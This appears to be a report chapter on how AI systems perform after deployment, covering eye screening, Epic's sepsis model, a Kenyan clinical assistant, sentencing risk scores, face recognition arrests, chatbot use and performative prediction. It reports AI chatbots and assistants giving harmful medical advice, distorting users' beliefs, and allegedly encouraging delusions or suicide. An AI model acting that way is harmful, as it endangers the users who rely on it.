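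By a rough calculation, faster results would get more people to a specialist than a perfect model would. Suppose 100 people with serious eye disease come for screening. The model rejects the photographs of 20 and finds the disease in 73 of the other 80. The clinic refers both groups, 93 people in all. If results are slow and people attend at the lower Rwandan rate, 37 of them see a specialist. Faster results, with the higher Rwandan rate, would raise that by 11, to 48. If the clinic kept the slow results but had a perfect model, it would refer all 100, and the number attending would rise by only three, to 40.

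Moving an eye examination into a regular diabetes visit can achieve more than speeding it up. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reviews the ACCESS trial, in which young people with diabetes received either an AI eye examination during their regular diabetes visit or the usual referral and some education. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. This result follows almost directly from the design, since the first group didn't have to make another trip. But 64% of those in the first group with abnormal results went on to see an eye-care provider, even though this required a separate trip.

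### How much accuracy the Thai model lost

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) found that Google's model still worked outside the laboratory, despite the rejected photographs. The study followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For disease that threatened sight, the model was 94.7% accurate. It caught 91.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the same images, and it raised false alarms about as rarely as they did.

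Most of the trouble that Beede and colleagues saw therefore came from the setting and from a quality rule that did not suit it. The accuracy figures do not cover patients whose eyes the staff could not photograph, because the study excluded them. The study also shows how much follow-up care a screening program needs, as the clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for eye disease, poor vision or unreadable images.

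Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report more than one million screenings in total, with results in as little as two minutes. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom the model had screened in India. The model caught 97.0% of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate disease, so none of them received an all-clear. Several of the researchers work for Google, but a random sample from routine use is much better evidence than a laboratory test.

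### Records and laboratory results

A model that reads hospital records can help staff only if the relevant facts are entered before staff have worked out the answer themselves. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

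In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 2,552 patients had sepsis and the model missed 67% of them. It also raised alerts for nearly 7,000 patients, about 18% of the total. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

A common way to grade such a model is to pick one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, and check whether the first has the higher score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 63% of the time at Michigan, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. Part of this gap comes from the definition of sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined sepsis using billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered imprecise. The move to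 a new hospital therefore doesn't explain the whole gap.

Another problem was that much of the model's apparent skill came from cases that clinicians had already begun to suspect. When clinicians suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures and start antibiotics, and these orders enter the records that the model uses. A follow-up study of 77,000 adults, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), tested the model on information from different stages of a hospital stay. HealthITAnalytics reports that with only the data from before a blood culture, the model's accuracy was around 53%, barely better than guessing.

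Epic replaced the model in 2022. The new version learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 health care organizations still had the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Both versions scored the same patients, so the difference in their performance is due to the models and not the setting. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the site, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. When the new version detected sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before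 clinicians did.

The new version still depends on fast laboratory work, which many hospitals can't always provide. Epic advises them to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. They set the alert level so that the model would catch 60% of the remaining cases, which is only 42% of all cases if the excluded ones count as missed. A faster laboratory could raise that figure without any improvement in the model.

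### Alert load

Alerts also take up staff time, and Wong and colleagues' figures for Michigan can be used to estimate how many patients the model flagged. In 121 days, 1,345 patients who met the study's conditions had sepsis, and the model flagged 60% of them, or 807. Only 13% of flags were correct, so it must have flagged about 6,200 patients in total, or about 51 a day, of whom about 44 did not have sepsis.

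The study does not report how long staff spent on each flag. If a nurse took ten minutes to check a patient, the flags would take 8.5 hours a day, slightly more than a full shift, or 77 minutes for each correct flag. At five minutes per check, both figures would halve. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how much the patients gain from earlier treatment, which the study did not measure.

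This estimate counts each patient once, but the model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes and can raise repeated alerts for the same patient. Staff at Michigan would have to answer 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. At ten minutes per alert, that is almost six hours of work. A hospital can reduce this load considerably by silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, but most of the remaining alerts are still false.

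The original model had a similar problem. The 2021 study calculated that clinicians would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's reply that Michigan had set the alert level too low, which would produce more false alarms. Epic also pointed to a South Carolina study that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A higher alert level would have reduced the false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of sepsis cases, would have missed even more.

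Alerts can increase when staff are least able to handle them. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had canceled elective surgery.

### The same product in another hospital

Selbst and colleagues' portability trap is easy to see in the results from the four health systems. All of them used the new Epic model and had tuned it on their own past patients:

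| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flags that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Emory used an alert level of 37 and Michigan used 14. Swapping them would have led to more missed cases at Michigan and more false alarms for Emory's staff.

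Michigan and MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, both had about 270 visits a day in the study, but at the same 60% sensitivity, the model flagged about 14 patients a day at MetroHealth and 51 at Michigan. If each check took ten minutes, MetroHealth's staff would need less than two and a half hours a day. A manager who planned Michigan's staffing from MetroHealth's experience would provide less than a third of the time required.

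Wong and colleagues suggest that much of the variation comes from the patients. Michigan treats more complicated cases, and more of its patients develop sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict than an infection they already have on arrival. The model does lose accuracy between sites for these reasons. The shortage of early blood counts and the staff time depend on the setting, and a hospital can address them.

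The performance of AI eye screening varies between products as well as places. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that several algorithms tested for use in Indian public clinics caught between 59.7% and 97.7% of cases and correctly cleared between 14.3% and 96.0% of healthy patients. A clinic using the algorithm that cleared the fewest would refer about six of every seven healthy people. Success in one country is also an unreliable guide to success in another. Public health systems in other countries already use AI for eye screening, but a New Zealand project to offer it to Pacific peoples ran into a range of difficulties, as Dobson, Jin and Whittaker (2026) report in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand*.

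### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had to find a point in a short visit when clinicians could use advice. It first programmed reminders for some common conditions into its medical records, but fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its next tool, AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a visit when the clinician asked. Thitu (2025), in *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety*, reports that the advice was often useful, but clinicians rarely asked for it because asking interrupted their work. Penda then built the tool into the record system, where it checks notes automatically, and clinicians used it more.

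Shroff (2025) reports in *Kenya’s AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters* that clinicians who had this version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in Penda's first study of it. A randomized trial in 16 clinics, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. Researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

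ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the officers with the tool kept better notes and planned treatment better.

The trial is weak evidence that the tool does nothing for patients. With equal groups, each would have had only about 100 failures, and chance could easily produce a difference of half a percentage point. A tool that prevented one failure in five would lower the rate from 2.0% to 1.6%, which a trial of this size could miss. Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had prompted her to refer an infant whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Treating such a defect early might make a large difference over several years, even if it made none within 14 days.

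Clinicians may also have made better decisions without improving their patients' health. A correct treatment plan helps only if the patient can get the drug and takes it, and many minor infections clear up whatever the clinician does. The headline results do not distinguish between these explanations.

Showing advice to every clinician also means they see more bad advice. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite a study of a language-model assistant in sixteen Kenyan clinics. In that study, 7.8% of visits included a harmful recommendation, most often about medication. Clinicians followed it at least partly in 59% of those visits, or nearly one in twenty visits overall. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

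## Uses the designers did not plan for

The Kenyan clinicians used their assistant for the job Penda had built it for, but many systems later acquire a second use, usually through steps that each look sensible. An output that already exists for one purpose looks relevant to a second decision. Reusing it costs almost nothing, while a new tool would need a budget and a year of work. Since the system has already passed its tests, nobody tests it for the second decision.

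Suppose a bank's loan model ranks applicants correctly but estimates everyone's default risk at twice its true value. Applicants with true risks of 2%, 4% and 10% get scores of 4%, 8% and 20%. The bank approves anyone who scores below 15%, so it accepts the first two and rejects the third, as intended. Then another department starts using the scores to set interest rates, and the applicant with a 4% risk pays the rate for an 8% risk. The model hasn't changed, and its original test was sound, but setting rates requires accurate risk estimates, not just the correct ranking that was enough for approvals.

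### From the prison to the courtroom

Off-label use means using a system for a purpose it was not intended for. The term comes from medicine, where doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions that regulators have not approved them to treat. *Punishing Risk* (Collins, 2018) applies the term to risk scores in criminal sentencing, and Suresh and Guttag cite that paper in their example of deployment bias.

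Prisons and probation offices adopted tools such as COMPAS to manage people after sentencing. Under the theory behind the tools, staff try to reduce risk. They identify who is likely to reoffend, look for causes that can change, such as drug use, and choose a program the person can follow. High-risk people get the most help, partly because intensive programs can make low-risk people more likely to reoffend. A meta-analysis cited by Collins found that such programs cut reoffending by 19% among high-risk offenders and raised it by 4% among low-risk ones.

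A handful of jurisdictions began giving the scores to sentencing judges around 2000, and Collins, in *Numbers game*, counts more than twenty that now do so. Collins sums up the appeal: "why not use that information broadly?" Corrections departments already had the tools, and judges were already guessing who would reoffend, so a better guess looked like an obvious improvement.

Courts have used risk scores in sentencing even though the makers of the tools had warned against it. The LSI-R, which Indiana's courts use, was never designed "to assist in establishing the just penalty", according to its manual. In Wisconsin, presentence reports must include a similar warning about COMPAS. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis received such a warning but still cited his high score as a reason to rule out probation. The state's supreme court endorsed the warning and upheld the sentence.

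Supporters of using risk scores in sentencing distinguish how severe a sentence is from where the offender serves it. They argue that a score may help a judge choose between prison and probation because that choice concerns only place. Collins replies, persuasively, that the distinction fails because prison is a more severe punishment than probation.

### Why a forecast does not settle a sentence

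The usefulness of a forecast of reoffending to a judge depends on the reason for punishing. Retributive theories hold that punishment should fit the wrong a person has already done. Suppose two men commit a burglary together and are equally to blame, but one has a higher risk score because he is younger and has no job. A retributivist would give them the same sentence, because the score is about crimes that have not happened.

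Other theories justify punishment by its results, and these require different predictions depending on the result sought. To rehabilitate an offender, a judge needs to know which treatment would change his behavior. To deter crime, she needs to know how he and others would respond to the threat of a longer sentence. To protect the public by locking him up, she needs to know what he would do if free and how much harm it would cause. A general risk score provides only part of this last prediction. Collins argues that sentencing by score therefore changes the tools' purpose from rehabilitating people to confining them, although its supporters usually promote it as a way to rehabilitate.

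Most of the tools also count any new offense, however small, and some count any new arrest. A tool like this would rate an offender with a 60% chance of shoplifting again as four times the risk of one with a 15% chance of committing a serious assault, but most people would be far more afraid of the second. The ranking may be good enough for a probation officer assigning places in a program, but a judge who uses it to decide whom to imprison may lock up the less dangerous offender.

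Mistakes also do more harm when a judge uses the score for sentencing than when a prison uses it to choose programs. Designers tend to make the tools overestimate risk, because a missed reoffender is more visible than a harmless person with a high score. In prison, a harmless person with a high score may have to attend classes he does not need, but a judge can give him a longer sentence. The inputs are also a problem in sentencing. Information about poor schooling and unemployment helps prison staff choose a program, but in *Buck v. Davis* (2017) the US Supreme Court held that the law "punishes people for what they do, not who they are". A judge who relies on the score may add months to a sentence partly because the offender never finished school.

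The best defense of using risk scores in sentencing is that judges will predict reoffending with or without a score, and their own guesses may also be harsh on the unemployed. Collins's forecast that scores could increase imprisonment also has weak support, since Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's score left overall imprisonment roughly unchanged. Virginia is the exception to the complaint that scores used in sentencing were designed for something else, because it built its tool for sentencing. Retributivists would still object to using the score, as they would to any forecast.

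Defenders of a tool sometimes appeal to its intended use too. Collins cites a rebuttal by Anthony Flores and colleagues to ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. They objected that the reporters had tested the tool on defendants awaiting trial, although its makers had developed it for people under supervision after conviction. If that objection is right, it also counts against any court that uses COMPAS before trial.

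### When a lead becomes an identification

Police face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database and returns the faces that look most similar. Many police departments tell officers to treat a result only as a lead, a reason to investigate someone. An arrest requires probable cause, roughly a good reason to believe that a specific person committed the crime. It is tempting to treat a lead as probable cause, because the detective already has a name and checking an alibi takes work.

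The same software can be excellent for unlocking a phone and poor for finding a culprit in a database. Suppose it mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons. That error rate is very good for unlocking a phone, which takes a single comparison. But a search of a database of 10 million people would produce about ten false matches, and one true match if the culprit is in the database. Without other evidence, each match has at most a one in eleven chance of being right.

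Robert Dillon's arrest shows how police can come to treat such a match as grounds for arrest. Dillon, a commercial crabber, lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, where a man had tried to lure a child. A sheriff's employee ran grainy surveillance pictures through the software, which returned what Biometric Update describes as a 93 percent match. A similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup, and the police got a warrant. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the police did not tell the court that a witness had called the suspect a "regular" at the restaurant, or that license plate readers had found no sign of Dillon's car nearby. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors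 later dropped the case. The ACLU represents Dillon in his lawsuit, so this is one side's account.

The software had searched for someone who resembled the man in the pictures, so a witness who compared Dillon with a few random faces was likely to choose him whether or not he was guilty. The lineup therefore only appeared to be independent confirmation. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. In other cases an officer just compared the two photographs and agreed with the software.

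A warning can also get lost as a result passes from one person to the next. Yu and Wessler describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. After a fraud at bank branches in Maryland, an investigator at the bank's headquarters emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from "facial recognition software", but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

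Yu and Wessler list 14 people whom American police wrongly arrested after false face recognition matches. By June 2026 the ACLU's count was 15. Neither the list of names nor the ACLU's June list of states covers the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky, which would bring the total to at least 16. The true number is probably higher. A 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, listed in the AI Incident Database, found that police had arrested hundreds of people after face recognition matches and seldom disclosed that they had used the software. Most of those people may well have been guilty. Nobody can calculate how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest without knowing how many searches the police run and how many arrests follow.

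Some of these errors are faults in the model. Yu and Wessler point to studies that found more false matches among people of color, women, the young and the old, and better software would help with those. But returning a lookalike is part of what a similarity search does. The police often had evidence that should have stopped them, and their failures to heed it arose in *h*. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect in the footage, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted.

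Telling officers that a match is only a lead has not been enough. Osorio alleges in his complaint that the police department in Florence, Kentucky, already had such a policy when a detective there had him arrested for check fraud. The detective denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed and refused to shield the detective from liability at this stage. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

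Detroit paid $300,000 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested, Action News Jax reports, and its officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo lineup. The rule targets lineups that falsely confirm a match, and Indiana has enacted a similar one. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition.

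A ban or rule in one police department may not stop its officers from using another department's results. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had no AI face recognition of their own, according to KQ2, but the neighboring city of West Fargo did, and its system flagged Angela Lipps of Tennessee as a suspect in a bank fraud. She spent six months in jail. Her lawsuit alleges that the Fargo police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). The department at first defended its safeguards. A week later, its chief apologized and announced new limits, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

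### Chatbots with no particular purpose

A risk score has a manual that states its purpose, so a judge can tell when she is using the score for something else. A general-purpose chatbot has almost no stated purpose to depart from. Companies offer the same product for writing code, planning meals and settling arguments, and a user can switch between these in the middle of a conversation. A developer cannot list every use in advance, let alone test each one, so how people actually use the chatbot matters a great deal.

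In the companies' own figures, personal conversations and role-play appear rare. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that more than 70% of messages in a large sample from ordinary accounts had nothing to do with work, but only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that users sought emotional support or personal advice in 2.9% of conversations. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations.

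404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

These results are compatible, because the companies counted messages or conversations and Gallup counted people. Someone who sends a chatbot 100 messages about homework and two about a breakup belongs to Gallup's 68%, but only about 2% of her messages are personal. The samples also differ, because OpenAI's study left out users who gave their age as under 18, and Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even 1.9% of them is roughly 340 million messages a week.

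Anthropic's study also found that in some long conversations, people who had come for coaching or counseling ended up using Claude for company. A test that checks one answer at a time would miss this change of purpose, because no single message marks it.

It is less clear whether such use harms people. In the Gallup study, those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to seek company in a chatbot, and about 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week randomized trial with 981 people. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. However, the researchers randomized the type of chatbot and the topics, not the amount of use,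 so the trial does not show whether heavier use led to these outcomes or the reverse.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rates were much higher on personal subjects such as relationships. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favorably, so a company that relied on ratings could miss the problem.

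Some of the worst cases are now before the courts. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The states have yet to prove their allegations, and even proven cases would not show how often such conversations go wrong.

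### Who answers for an unplanned use?

One view is that the user or buyer is responsible. The makers of the LSI-R and COMPAS wrote down what their tools were for, and courts used them for other purposes anyway. A detective has the authority to arrest, can check an alibi and knows that a match is only a lead, while the company that wrote the software may never hear of the case. If developers were responsible for everything people did with a product, they might stop offering tools with many uses. The Kentucky ruling fits this view because the defendant is the detective.

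The opposing view is that developers should design for any use they can foresee, even one they advise against. Anyone who gives a judge a number labeled "risk of violence" can predict that she will consider it at sentencing. A vendor also sees the same mistake across many customers, each of whom may be making it for the first time. The vendor can change the product as well as the manual. Face recognition software could return several candidates instead of one, leave out the percentage, and attach a notice to every result that stays with it when forwarded. Nobody has shown that these changes would prevent wrongful arrests, but they would address the step that failed in Kimberlee Williams's case.

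Much of the dispute depends on what each party could have known and easily prevented, which varies from case to case. The company whose software produced Williams's name could hardly have predicted the chain of emails, but the Maryland detectives could have looked up where she lived. With chatbots, the developer bears more responsibility, because the user may be a distressed 15-year-old who has read no terms of service, while the company can study what people do with its product, as OpenAI and Anthropic both have. Both have published figures on personal advice, so neither can call that use unforeseeable. However, this standard could reward companies for not studying how people use their products, unless the law also expects them to do so.

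Developers can be held responsible for foreseeable uses without having to forbid them. Collins accepts that off-label prescribing is often good for patients and that an unplanned use is not wrong merely because nobody planned it. Anthropic found that people's language became slightly more positive over the course of supportive conversations with Claude, although it could not tell whether the effect lasted. A chatbot's advice may be better than none for someone who has nobody else to ask late at night. A company that blocked every personal question would prevent some harm but also take away that advice, and it would need evidence about both effects to know whether blocking did more good than harm.

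## Societies that change over time or react to the system

A loan model can start making bad decisions after a few years even if the bank still uses it for its original purpose, with trained staff and working computers. Borrowers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the bank, or because the bank started scoring them. Friedman and Nissenbaum's concept of emergent bias includes harm from social change in general, while the ripple-effect trap concerns changes that the system itself causes.

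A bank can usually catch up with changes in society that happen independently of its model by retraining the model on recent cases, but if borrowers are reacting to the model, each new version may set off another reaction.

### Couples in the residents' match

In the United States, a central program assigns new medical graduates to their first hospital jobs, called residencies. Graduates and hospitals rank each other, and an algorithm pairs them. When the program began in the 1950s, few graduates were married to each other. Friedman and Nissenbaum report that once many couples entered the match, the program placed them worse than single applicants until it changed its algorithm.

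A method made for single people can fail couples. Suppose Ana ranks a Boston hospital first and a Chicago hospital second, while her husband Ben ranks Chicago first and Boston second. An algorithm that treats them separately could give both their first choice and leave them 850 miles apart, although each would rather take their second choice and live together. Ana can't express "Boston, if Ben gets Boston too" by ranking single hospitals. The program now lets couples rank pairs of jobs.

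More of the same data would not have helped, because the algorithm needed a new kind of input. A count of graduates who got their first choice would even have included Ana and Ben as two successes.

### Law that changes after the program is written

In the 1980s, researchers turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program that determined whether someone was a citizen. The law also depends on how courts continue to interpret the act, and the program had no way to incorporate new case law. Friedman and Nissenbaum point out that if the courts recognized a new group as citizens, the program would still classify its members as non-citizens.

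If the group were small, the program's overall accuracy would barely fall, although every member would get a wrong answer. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a failure that the design made possible, but do not report that it misled anyone.

### Zombie predictions

Courts often adopt risk scores as part of a wider bail reform, which may also include text message reminders of hearings and help with getting to court. In their 2018 article *Danger Ahead*, Logan Koepke and David Robinson argue that these measures make the scores out of date, resulting in what they call "zombie predictions". The scores are based on data from earlier defendants who had no such help, so they overstate the risk that today's defendants will miss court.

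Suppose 20% of defendants with a certain score used to miss court, and reminders cut this to 12%. A county that restricts anyone whose risk exceeds 15% will keep restricting these people, even though their risk is now below its limit. If reminders reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, the score still ranks defendants correctly, so an evaluator who checks only the ranking will miss the error. The county may not find it in its own records either, because it never learns whether the people it jailed would have come to court.

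Koepke and Robinson predict this error from how reforms change defendants' behavior, but they did not measure it. Reform could also have the opposite effect in some places, because a county that releases more people will release some whom it would once have jailed, and past data contain little about how such people behave after release. In either case, the county can retrain the score on defendants from after the reform once enough of their cases have ended.

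### Job applications after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures a more recent change in the market for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for a job and write a short proposal. Before language models were common, employers valued proposals tailored to the job. An increase of one standard deviation in tailoring, a sizable but ordinary difference, improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

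After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. In April 2023 the platform had introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with this tool, workers tended to have spent less effort on the more tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert measured these changes, but their figures on who gets hired come from a model of the market. They simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures reflect only the loss of this information. In the real market, language models may also have changed the jobs on offer and how productive workers are.

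If an employer had trained a screening model on proposals from 2021, it would have scored tailored proposals higher. By 2024, it would have been giving people higher scores for using a chatbot, even if nobody knew the model existed.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Often, though, the model itself causes the change. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and analyze them mathematically.

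Standard machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution *D*, which describes how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with *D(θ)*. Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *D(θ)* is the distribution that results once people act on that model. If *ℓ(Z; θ)* is the loss, or penalty for error, on a case *Z*, the performative risk is the average loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

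*PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)*

A model's parameters affect its predictions and, once people act on those predictions, the cases it is used on. A test before release uses cases from before anyone acted on the model, so it doesn't measure how well the model will perform after release.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases it brings about. In symbols, a stable *θ\** satisfies

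*θ\* = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ\*)*

Retraining a stable model on fresh data would simply return the same model.

Suppose a bank forecasts that *θ* of every 100 borrowers will default and sets its interest rates accordingly, and that an average of 10 + 0.5*θ* then default. When the bank charged nothing extra for risk, 10 in 100 defaulted, so its first model forecasts 10. The bank raises its rates to match, and 15 default. It retrains on the new data and forecasts 15, but 17.5 default. The next forecasts are 17.5 and 18.75, and later ones approach 20, where the forecast would match the default rate because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

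### When retraining settles down

Retraining does not always lead to a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if

*ε < γ/β*

The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the distribution can move when the model changes by one unit. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, roughly the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. *γ* is a lower limit on how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum, and *β* is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change when the model or the data change. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ/γ*.

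For a single forecast and squared error, *β* and *γ* both equal 2, so the condition is just *ε* < 1. In the bank's case *ε* is 0.5, and the distance from 20 halves each time, from 10 to 5 to 2.5. Other reactions give other results:

| Average outcome when the forecast is θ | ε | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 from below |
| 30 − 0.5θ | 0.5 | 10, 25, 17.5, 21.25 | Approaches 20 from both sides |
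| 30 − θ | 1 | 10, 20, 10, 20 | Never settles |
| 10 + 1.5θ | 1.5 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Keeps growing |

In the rows with a minus sign, a high forecast lowers the outcome, as can happen with traffic. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a route-planning app whose users avoid roads where it predicts a jam, which makes the prediction wrong. In an extreme version, every driver avoids a road if the app forecasts a jam and takes it if the app forecasts clear traffic. Neither forecast can then come true, and an app that retrains every day will alternate between them forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove the same point with an abstract example.

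A small trial of the app would give little warning, because if only one driver in a hundred has the app, the others fill the road and the predicted jam still happens.

### A stable forecast can still do harm

When the bank's forecast reaches 20, it matches the outcome, so an auditor who compares the two will find no error. But twice as many people default as when the bank charged nothing extra for risk. A stable forecast matches the outcomes it helped to produce, and those outcomes may be worse than they were before.

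Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk does not solve this. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the lowest-risk model and the stable model can differ. Their arithmetic also applies to a school that forecasts each pupil's chance of graduating. Suppose that with a forecast of 50% for everyone, half the pupils would have a 70% chance and the other half a 30% chance. Every 10 points that a forecast is above or below 50% moves the pupil's real chance two points in the same direction, perhaps because teachers give more attention to pupils they expect to succeed. The stable forecasts are then 75% and 25%, which match the pupils' real chances once the forecasts have had their effect.

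Forecasts of 83% and 17% would have a slightly lower average squared error, about 0.183 compared with 0.188. They would be too extreme, since the real rates would be about 77% and 23%. But they would also push the real rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict and lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. A school that chose this model for its accuracy would lower the weaker pupils' chances of graduating from 25% to 23%. The loss measures only prediction error, so a school that wants more pupils to graduate has to measure graduation separately.

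The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, whenever the bank introduces it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) argues that people respond to the history of a bank's models as well as to the current one. Some groups also learn about a new model sooner than others, so the data can keep shifting even if the bank doesn't change the model. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on real credit records, but they used a formula to simulate how applicants would respond. Their findings about retraining are therefore mathematical and simulated, and nobody could determine *ε* for an actual bank from them.

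### Warnings that should turn out wrong

Some predictions are made so that people can prevent the predicted outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a school that offers extra help to students who seem unlikely to graduate. If the help works, more of them graduate than the model predicted, and its measured accuracy falls.

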